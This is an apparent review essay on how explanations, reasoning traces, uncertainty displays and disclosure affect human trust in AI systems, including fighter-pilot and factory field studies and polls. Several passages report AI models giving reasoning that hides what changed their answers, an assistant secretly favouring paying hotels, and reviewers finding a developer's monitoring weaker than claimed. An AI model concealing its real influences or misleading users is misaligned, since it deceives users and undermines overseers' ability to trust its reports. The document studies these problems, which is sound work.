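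A more recent experiment seems to show that people trust AI systems more when they get more explanation. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, built a loan-approval game with two models, one about 90 per cent accurate and the other about 65 per cent. Average trust on a five-point scale rose from 2.98 with no explanation to 3.51 with a list of the most important factors, 3.87 with a more detailed explanation, and 4.22 with an interactive explanation that people could question.

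Only 15 people took part in the study, so about four received each kind of explanation. Sunny considers this enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but the standard calculation for four groups gives about 180 people. Sunny also reports that participants accepted the less accurate model more readily when they could follow or challenge its reasoning, and connects this with a sense of fairness. It could equally mean that the explanations raised trust in a model that deserved less of it.

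### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer, and often links to sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with answers from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, with links to three real and mostly accurate sources, with both, or with neither.

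The last column of this table is the average of people's accuracy on questions that Theta got right and questions that it got wrong:

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

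Explanations led people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction. The scores were low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible.

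The better format depends on how often the assistant is right. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would be correct about 74 per cent of the time with explanations and sources, and 69 per cent with sources alone. The two formats would do equally well if the assistant were right about 57 per cent of the time. With a good assistant, people would make more errors by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones, and someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90 per cent of the time.

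Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. On questions that Theta got wrong, people who opened a source usually still accepted the wrong answer, but they were correct 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who ignored the sources.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to 4,927 people, a sample representative of US adults. Links raised trust in the answers, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Li and Aral measured trust as how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy people found the text. People who trusted the answers more spent less time on them, but Li and Aral did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

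*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that trust typically falls once people check references and find them wrong. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does some of this checking by matching each claim in an answer to evidence in scientific papers. It marks unsupported claims and findings that the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this interface and with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less when using PaperTrail, but changed its text by about as much either way. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think the researchers kept relying on the text to avoid a tiring task.

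More visible evidence can also raise trust. When Xu and colleagues (2026) added signs to AI-assisted climate stories that let readers verify claims at a glance, readers reported more trust and looked at the sources more often. This result is compatible with PaperTrail's if people respond to what the evidence shows, because PaperTrail drew attention to gaps, which should lower trust in the text.

General information about how AI works seems to affect trust much less than evidence about a particular answer. Knowing that chatbots predict text, for example, does not tell a reader whether an answer about a drug is right. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's description of how its AI search works, which had no effect on trust on average. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information, found that explaining how language models work did not significantly change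 trust either, though the effect was close to significant (p = 0.071).

Even explaining a specific output may have little effect. Mao and colleagues gave some of the Reddit users in their study a panel explaining why the assistant had produced its analysis. The panel did not reliably change how able, principled or well-meaning the assistant seemed.

### Why fluent explanations make wrong answers convincing

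An explanation is evidence for an answer only if right answers tend to come with better explanations than wrong ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds that the answer is right, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of such a good explanation if the answer is right ÷ chance of one if it is wrong)

Suppose half of an assistant's answers are right, so the odds that a given answer is right are 1 to 1. If 90 per cent of right answers and 45 per cent of wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, a user who reads a convincing explanation should raise the odds to 2 to 1. If the figure is 90 per cent for both, the user should keep the odds at 1 to 1.

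Theta's explanations were close to the second case. Without sources, people rated the quality of the justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, and it could produce a justification for right and wrong answers alike. The explanations still made people more confident. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised confidence in the final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 and cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 65 to 28 per cent.

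Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lack the time or knowledge to test an explanation judge it by surface features such as fluency. Companies tune language models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that users overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers, especially when its explanations were longer.

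In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments for an answer to a common-sense question made implausible answers seem more plausible, but made highly plausible correct answers seem less so. Perhaps people wonder why an obvious answer needs an argument.

People accepted Theta's wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83 per cent when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One gave Brazil 213 million of South America's 430 million people but still concluded that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's population. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights such contradictions, since many readers evidently miss them.

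Another remedy is to make people think for themselves before they accept the advice, for instance by requiring them to answer first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which such measures could reduce over-reliance but required more effort.

### Displayed reasoning and two-sided explanations

Some models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Showing users the trace seems like a natural form of transparency because it appears to reveal how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing the trace helps people spot errors. Participants who had finished high school judged a model's answers to eight problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could have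 solved the problems themselves.

Each participant saw one of five formats. The one-sided explanation argued that the answer was correct, while the two-sided explanation gave arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
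| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers just as often. By the difference in the last column, traces and two-sided explanations did equally well. These figures don't support the paper's sharp contrast, in which traces persuade people without informing them and only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

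People shown the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least often, which would matter most where mistakes have serious consequences. But each group had only 25 people, and each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. A seven-point gap between two such percentages is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The two-sided explanation is promising but needs a much larger test.

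The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than how it is presented. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a model's reasoning while they checked facts. Correct reasoning raised their trust and confidence, and so did expressions of certainty. Whether the reasoning appeared immediately, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference. The effect of expressed certainty is a concern because a model can sound certain when it is wrong.

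Displayed reasoning can also make people less likely to use knowledge that the model lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this effect from an experiment in which 752 people screened job applicants with an AI's help and saw no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. The operators in the vehicle experiments needed this kind of knowledge, from intelligence reports, to catch the planner's mistakes. Lengthy explanations from the planner might have made them less likely to use it.

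### Stated uncertainty

If a model could mark its doubtful answers, people would know when to check. The problem is partly one of measurement. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing uncertainty to 192 people answering hard medical questions. One display gave a single figure for the whole answer, which the model estimated itself. Another broke the answer into a claim with arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. The last shaded individual words according to the probability the model had given them:

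uncertainty of a word = 1 − probability of the word

This formula measures uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A model that is uncertain whether to use "often" or "usually" gives each a low probability even when the medical claim is well established. It may also give a high probability to every word of a common misconception.

None of the uncertainty displays made people significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7 per cent with no uncertainty information and between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent with it. People's confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly either, but shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, so the shading seems to have made the system more persuasive without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

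The display of separate arguments, by contrast, left agreement unchanged but reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened links on 32 per cent of questions and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent for people shown no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that a clear display lets people judge reliability without leaving the page. Checking less would be reasonable if the displayed uncertainty figures were accurate, but the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident estimates that current methods produce.

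Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting, with orange for text in which the model had low confidence and green for high confidence. The highlighting lowered trust even when some of the text was green, though orange alone lowered it more. People may have taken any highlighting as a sign that something was wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, and had better results than others had with colours. Users' confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy, and users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This approach works only as well as the model's internal confidence predicts its errors. People may also be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones when the stated confidence is the same, as in the vehicle experiments with confidence labels.

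### Assistants that are always wrong

People might learn to distrust a bad assistant from experience, as the feedback loop in the 1995 model predicts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods of analysis published in advance.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and could change their answers. Jones and colleagues told the language model which answer to argue for. Over the first four questions it was always right, right half of the time or always wrong. On the last question it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer:

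| Experiment | Always right so far | Right half of the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants learned the correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participants did not learn them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participants learned the correct answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: participants did not learn them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Participants relied less on a bad assistant only if they found out the correct answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, an assistant that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent in the last row could be due to chance.

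The percentages in the first two experiments are high partly because the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimated how often people would switch by chance as (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, where *c* is their initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a confidence of 0.2 would switch 40 per cent of the time by chance. Even so, 61 per cent is well above chance, and the assistant had just made four mistakes in a row. In the third experiment, the last question was the one the participant had been most confidently right about, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer.

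The conversations made people more confident but not more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. Accuracy did not improve partly because the assistant was designed to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. But people who could tell good arguments from bad should still have ended up above 50 per cent.

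Participants recognised some bad arguments. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, they adopted the assistant's answers to the early questions, on which they already felt confident, 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. But resisting some of its false claims did not make them rely on it less later.

Participants' opinions of the assistant also differed from how they used it. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as being wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. Judged by a questionnaire alone, their trust would have seemed at least partly calibrated.

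Participants also could not tell an honest mistake from deception. After four errors with feedback, they rated the two explanations about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. In the 1995 model's terms, they could not tell whether the assistant lacked ability or integrity. The distinction matters because asking about other subjects gets around an assistant's weakness in physics, but does not get around instructions to mislead.

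The third experiment also compared conversation with a hint that named an answer without giving reasons. Participants gave up their correct answer 42 per cent of the time after a conversation and 17 per cent after a hint, so reasons and discussion made a false answer more than twice as likely to succeed. Feedback also taught people to ignore hints from a source that was always wrong, so the assistant's record mattered in both cases.

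In the fourth experiment, the adviser was another participant in some conversations and an AI in the rest, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. Over all five questions, people agreed with AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent. On the last question, people agreed with the AI 55 per cent of the time if it had been right on half of the earlier questions and 90 per cent if it had been right on all of them. For human advisers, the figures were 45 and 51 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's messages were about four times as long as people's, so its advantage may come partly from the same surface features that make explanations persuasive.

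Trust in the AI seems to have started high and fallen only when people saw evidence of errors. This differs from how a supervisor might start a new employee on small tasks and extend trust as the employee succeeds. High initial trust is reasonable if the assistants people used before were usually right. An assistant instructed to argue for false answers is an extreme case, but people probably need feedback to judge advice in other settings too. People who ask for advice about a diet or a career may wait years for the outcome, and then be unable to tell how much the advice contributed to it.

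### Whether the written reasoning is true

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer, which is a separate question from whether it helps people judge that answer. Many users assume that explanations are faithful. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine believed its explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

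Researchers measure faithfulness by changing something they expect to affect the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong choice.

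In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied a similar test to models that write long reasoning traces. They added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time, so a reader of the traces would usually not have learned what changed the answer. These results may not hold for later models or other kinds of influence.

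Another approach tests whether the model uses its written steps. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the final answer changed. The results varied widely between tasks, and on some the answer hardly depended on the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also cites work that found that a large portion of models' explanations did not support their own conclusions.

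Users also often see summaries, which are further removed from the model's computation than a trace. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries instead of the raw text. In their own experiment, people most often called the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the full traces). Because a different model had written those explanations afterwards, people's sense that they understand the system is a poor test of whether they do.

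The harm from unfaithful reasoning depends on how the reader uses it. Someone who checks each step of a mathematical argument can rely on the result even if the model reached it in some other way. Unfaithful reasoning does the most harm when people take it as evidence of the system's aims. The holiday assistant described earlier, which favours hotels that have paid its developer, could truthfully explain that a hotel is near the beach and has good reviews without mentioning the payment. Written reasoning can therefore support trust in an answer, but it is weak evidence of integrity or benevolence unless somebody has tested whether it leaves out such influences.

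### Disclosing the use of AI

When a writer discloses that AI helped with a text, the question is usually whether readers trust the writer. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people rated Airbnb hosts as less trustworthy if a label said that the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, although humans had written all the profiles. The lower ratings therefore came from the label and what people inferred from it, perhaps that the host had taken less care or was not sincere. A larger experiment in 2024 found no significant effect of AI labels on credibility. When Joos and colleagues showed 214 people posts without labels, AI rewriting made no detectable difference to trust, and people guessed which posts AI had altered no better than chance. The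 Airbnb result does not contradict the operator studies, because a planner's display gives reasons and predictions that help operators judge a particular plan, while an AI label gives no information about whether the text is accurate. The label can lower trust in writers who disclose that they used AI, while those who use the same tool without disclosing it avoid that loss of trust.

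## Field studies and surveys outside the laboratory

A factory worker whose raise depends on managers, or a pilot who could crash, has much more to lose than a student choosing routes on a screen in a laboratory. But field researchers seldom decide who gets a new system, so they have a harder time showing what made trust rise or fall.

### New appraisals at a factory

The clearest causal evidence comes from the plastics factory where Mayer and Davis tested their trust questionnaire. Workers there had complained that their appraisals did not reflect how well they worked, and that good work therefore did not lead to better pay. Under a new system, workers appraised themselves on a form that matched their supervisor's, and the two had to meet and settle their differences before the result went to the company. Top management bought the system ready-made, without involving the workers in the choice.

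Mayer and Davis surveyed the workers at the start of the study, after five months, and after 14 months. The company introduced the new appraisal system between the second and third surveys. Because the company appraised workers on the anniversary of the day they joined, only some had been appraised under the new system by the third survey. The rest served as the comparison group.

This division was close to random, because the month in which someone joins a company has no obvious connection with how they feel about its managers. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, length of service or propensity to trust, and their trust had changed at about the same rate in the five months before the second survey. The newly appraised workers' trust rose by about a third of a point more than the others'. A good year for the company would not explain this difference, since it should have raised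 trust in both groups.

The study was a quasi-experiment, because Mayer and Davis used a division that already existed instead of assigning people at random. Its main weakness is its small size, since only 22 of the 79 workers compared had gone through a new appraisal (one table in the article swaps the sizes of the two groups). Many workers left during the study, and those who had lost trust in management may have been the most likely to leave. Mayer and Davis also could not check whether the newly appraised workers had received bigger raises than before. Management said that its pay policy had not changed, but if the raises were bigger, they may have mattered more than the appraisals.

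Mayer and Davis also tested whether opinions of the appraisal system affected trust through perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, using only the third survey, which covered 185 workers. Those who believed that good work led to better pay and promotion rated top management higher on all three factors, and higher ratings on each factor went with more trust. Once the analysis included the factors, opinions of the appraisal system had no significant direct link to trust, so Mayer and Davis concluded that these opinions affected trust only through the three factors.

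This conclusion is less secure than the finding that trust rose. The third survey is a snapshot, and a worker who simply liked the managers might have given high ratings to the appraisals, the managers' honesty and everything else. The comparison of the two groups over time largely avoids this problem, but in that comparison none of the three factors rose significantly. The published estimates allow a rough check. If the factors carried the whole effect, multiplying the extra rise in each factor by its link to trust should reproduce the extra rise in trust:

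| | Extra rise among newly appraised workers | Link to trust | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Benevolence | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Integrity | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.20, and trust rose by 0.32, so the factors account for roughly three fifths of the rise. With so few workers, the rest could easily be due to chance.

The new appraisals increased openness, since supervisors had to tell workers which behaviour and results they expected. But workers also gained a say in their own appraisal. The study cannot separate the effects of these two changes, so it is only weak evidence that openness raises trust.

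Mayer and Davis also cite two earlier field studies that linked trust to behaviour. In one, veterinarians were more willing to delegate risky tasks, such as giving an anaesthetic, to staff they trusted. In the other, restaurants whose employees trusted the general manager had higher sales and profits over the next three quarters, and fewer employees left. Although the trust came first, a good manager could have produced both the trust and the results.

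### Fighter pilots and automatic recovery

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 just before it would crash, steers it clear and hands control back. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on. Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so they rely on it mostly by leaving it on.

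Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots' trust depended above all on whether it avoided intervening when they were in no danger. To prevent unnecessary interventions, the developers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up at the last moment that still felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The time between that moment and the last point at which the aircraft could still clear the ground is called the nuisance budget. The system has to act within this period, late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to avoid a crash.

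Unwanted activations matter so much partly because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one mission in 10,000 would end in a crash without the system, and the system prevents 98 per cent of such crashes, the upper end of its developers' goal. If it also took over needlessly on one mission in 1,000, there would be about ten unwanted activations for every rescue, and most pilots who had experienced an activation would have experienced only unwanted ones.

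The test pilots' trust grew as they saw during testing how reliably the system worked, and they became much more accepting once they no longer feared that it would interfere. Pilots in ordinary squadrons do not regularly see such demonstrations, so their trust is harder to study. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a longer project. Interviews over time can record opinions as they form, and pilots can say which events changed their minds. But a pilot may hear about a rescue, gain flying hours and get used to the display in the same few months, and may not know which of these changed their opinion.

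Pilots who have never needed the system have to learn from others that it saves lives. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 that the system was credited with saving, in Syria, and says researchers hoped for more such news as they worked to improve trust. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a later case in which the system rolled an aircraft upright after its pilot, from an allied country, passed out during training. By then, the system had been credited with four rescues.

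Published stories of rescues are good evidence that the system can work, but a poor basis for calibrated trust. Unwanted activations usually do not make the news, so pilots who relied on these stories could come to trust the system too much. They would also need to know how often it had taken over for no reason and how often it had failed to act.

Two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other as the aircraft gets closer to a possible crash, and meet when the system is about to take over. The test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the chevrons helped them anticipate the takeover. In the SAT model's terms, the chevrons show a prediction but not the reasoning behind it. The recovery was easy to understand because the system levels the wings and pulls up hard, as pilots learn to do in training, so a familiar action may need less explanation on a screen.

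Lyons and colleagues worried that the chevrons could also encourage pilots to take more risks, since they show how close the aircraft is to trouble. Transparency can lower perceived risk, and a pilot who expected a rescue might fly lower or more aggressively. If the system prevented 98 per cent of crashes, riskier flying would have to make emergencies 50 times as common to cancel out the benefit. But that assumes the new emergencies would be as easy to recover from as the old ones, which may not be true when a pilot deliberately flies at the system's limits.

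The interviews show what test pilots believed had shaped their trust, but not how much each feature contributed, because the pilots judged a system that had the chevrons, the familiar manoeuvre and few false alarms all at once. Surveys of more pilots also leave cause and effect unclear. For example, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) analysed answers from 142 F-16 pilots and found that those who considered the system useful were much more likely to use it. That belief may lead pilots to use the system, but using it may also convince them that it is useful.

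### What the public wants to know

Polls suggest that Americans do not trust AI much and would like more openness about it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked adults how often they think they "can trust the information generated by AI". According to a summary by AI Directory (2026), 3 per cent answered almost all of the time, 18 per cent most of the time, 49 per cent only some of the time and 27 per cent hardly ever. Yet 51 per cent told Quinnipiac that they had used AI to research topics they were curious about.

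That question is about accuracy, and someone who has used several chatbots may sensibly answer "only some of the time". In December 2025, YouGov came closer to asking about vulnerability when it asked 1,287 US adults how much they trusted AI systems to "go beyond providing information and make decisions". It reported that more exposure to AI had not led to more trust, and advised businesses to communicate clearly why people should trust AI. The advice is reasonable, but the poll did not test whether it would work.

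In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 28.9 per cent of Americans thought that generative AI systems can operate in the public's best interest, and 24.5 per cent thought that they are transparent about how they produce their output. These percentages don't show how far the two groups overlap, so they cannot establish that people doubt that AI can serve the public because they cannot see how it works. Even a strong overlap could simply mean that people who like AI answer both questions favourably.

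Support for disclosure is much broader than trust in AI. Rutgers University's August 2026 survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, found that fewer than 6 per cent of people disagreed with any of several proposed disclosure rules, such as requiring schools to disclose when AI evaluates students. Half said they were worried about AI, as did 48 per cent of those who use it every day. If hardly anyone opposes disclosure, support for it cannot explain why some people trust AI and others do not.

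A wish for transparency may reflect distrust. Mayer and Davis treated workers' wish to keep an eye on top management as a sign of lower trust. Someone who wants a hospital to disclose its use of AI may be planning to ask for a human doctor. Others may think they have a right to know, regardless of how the answer affects their trust, or may want regulators to have the information even if they never read it themselves. People also often ignore information once they have it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, for example, most participants never opened a source.

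A survey could test the effect of transparency by giving a random half of the respondents information about the system and then asking everyone how much they trust it. Li and Aral did something like this with Google's description of its AI search and found that the description did not change average trust.

Trends over time are weaker evidence. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70 per cent of Americans consider themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In 2026, 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but still more than in 2024. Depending on the starting year, one could argue that trust rises as knowledge grows or that it falls. Knowing about AI is also different from seeing how a company uses it. More people feared for jobs in 2026 than in 2025, which could have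 lowered trust by itself.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. Many people in these regions use the same chatbots, so the chatbots' transparency probably explains little of the difference.

### Reviewers who saw the withheld examples

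Expert reviewers can sometimes compare what a company tells the public with the evidence behind it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses several dangers from the company's AI models, including misalignment, in which a model has aims its developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. The public version of the report left out some material from the internal version.

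Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests advanced AI models, read the internal version of the report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was probably low. They based this judgement mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

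Here, fuller disclosure lowered confidence. The same reviewers could compare the public evidence with the withheld examples, so the difference does not come from comparing trusting readers with suspicious ones. But this is one case, and the direction of the change depended on what the examples contained. Examples that showed the monitoring catching every problem would presumably have raised the reviewers' confidence. Determining whether their trust also became better calibrated would require measuring how much the monitoring misses.

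The same disclosure might lower a reader's trust in Anthropic's monitoring but raise trust in its honesty. The company had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed before publication. The veto right still limits how much credit the company deserves, because the public would not have seen a review that it blocked.

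A second review, in November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts what the two versions of the August report said about this. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private one it conceded that the speed-up might plausibly be more. METR had the private report and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

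The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. Readers who accept METR's conclusions are therefore trusting METR, much as O'Neill argued that people have to trust auditors. But METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell where they are taking its word.

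## Reviews and meta-analyses

Many experiments and field studies on trust are too small to be conclusive on their own. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, which can reveal effects that each was too small to detect and show how much those effects vary between settings. Pooling does not correct the studies' faults, so if most of them exaggerate a link between openness and trust, the pooled estimate will be more precise but still exaggerated.

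### Ability, benevolence and integrity in 132 samples

Colquitt and colleagues conducted the fullest test of the 1995 model, using 132 samples from 119 articles about adults doing task-focused work. To test the model, they had to separate trust from trustworthiness, so their analysis of trust left out several popular questionnaires that also covered qualities such as the trustee's competence and honesty.

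Perceived ability, benevolence and integrity all correlated strongly with trust, but they also correlated with one another, at between 0.62 and 0.68. Colquitt and colleagues therefore also estimated each factor's separate contribution. A contribution of 0.39 for ability means that people who rate a manager's ability one standard deviation higher, but benevolence and integrity the same, report 0.39 standard deviations more trust.

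| | Correlation with trust | Separate contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the two figures in each row and adding the results gives 0.55, so the four together account for about 55 per cent of the differences in trust. All four contributions were significant, as the model predicts. Propensity made a small contribution even when people already had an opinion of the trustee.

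Honesty can still matter despite the low figure for integrity, because most of integrity's link with trust overlaps with that of the other factors. Integrity correlated much more strongly with trust in leaders (0.67) than with trust in co-workers (0.13), though only four samples covered co-workers and their results varied greatly. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and kept promises matter more when the other person has power over you.

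Colquitt and colleagues followed the 1995 paper in counting openness, loyalty and concern as parts of benevolence, so we cannot tell from the figures how much a manager gains from openness alone.

Thirteen samples, with 1,384 people in total, compared trust with risk taking, which covered actions such as delegating an important task, sharing information openly and choosing not to monitor someone. The correlation was 0.34, or 0.42 after correction for unreliable measurement. Squaring the corrected figure shows that trust and risk taking shared about 18 per cent of their variation.

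The strength of the link also varied a lot. The corrected correlations had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the true correlation would lie between 0.14 and 0.70 in about four out of five settings. Differences in perceived risk may explain some of this variation, because the pooled correlation does not account for the stakes.

In the model, the three factors affect behaviour only through trust. But when Colquitt and colleagues analysed all the variables together, ability and integrity still had direct links with risk taking (0.12 and 0.15), though smaller than trust's (0.25). Perhaps a supervisor sometimes delegates to a skilled employee simply because the job needs the skill.

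Most of these studies cannot establish causation, and many relied on the same people's answers, collected at one time, for every variable, which tends to inflate correlations. The inflation seems modest for job performance, since trust correlated at 0.36 with self-rated performance and at 0.31 with objective measures. The links between the three factors and trust cannot be checked this way, because both are the same person's opinions.

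### What moves trust in machines

In 2011, Peter Hancock and colleagues published an influential meta-analysis of trust in robots. They sorted the possible influences into characteristics of the person, the robot and the environment. The robot's characteristics, particularly its performance, had the strongest association with trust, while the environment had a moderate one. They found little evidence that differences between people mattered, although few studies had looked at them. Bhaskara cites this work for the idea that transparency could improve trust in autonomous systems.

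About a decade later, Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues pooled 65 articles on trust in AI and found a broader set of influences. Characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. Reliability was a significant influence, but so was how human the AI seemed, which need not be related to how well it works.

A meta-analysis can weigh only what researchers chose to vary, so it is weak evidence that machines earn trust mainly by performing well, much as ability contributed most to trust between people at work. Experimenters can easily make a robot right 60 per cent of the time for one group and 90 per cent for another, and a difference that large is hard to miss. Few have varied whose interests a robot serves. The holiday assistant that favours paying hotels would do well in an experiment that varied only whether the bookings went through.

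### Transparency and performance

The reviews of agent transparency give a clearer answer about decisions and workload than about trust. The results of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed in 2017, most of them US Army simulator experiments, look like this when separated by outcome:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of decisions | 4 | Usually better with reasons; further detail clearly helped in one |
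| Decision time | 3 | No change in two; longer in one experiment of the third |
| Situation awareness | 1 | Better with predictions; no further gain from uncertainty |
| Workload | 3 | No significant change |
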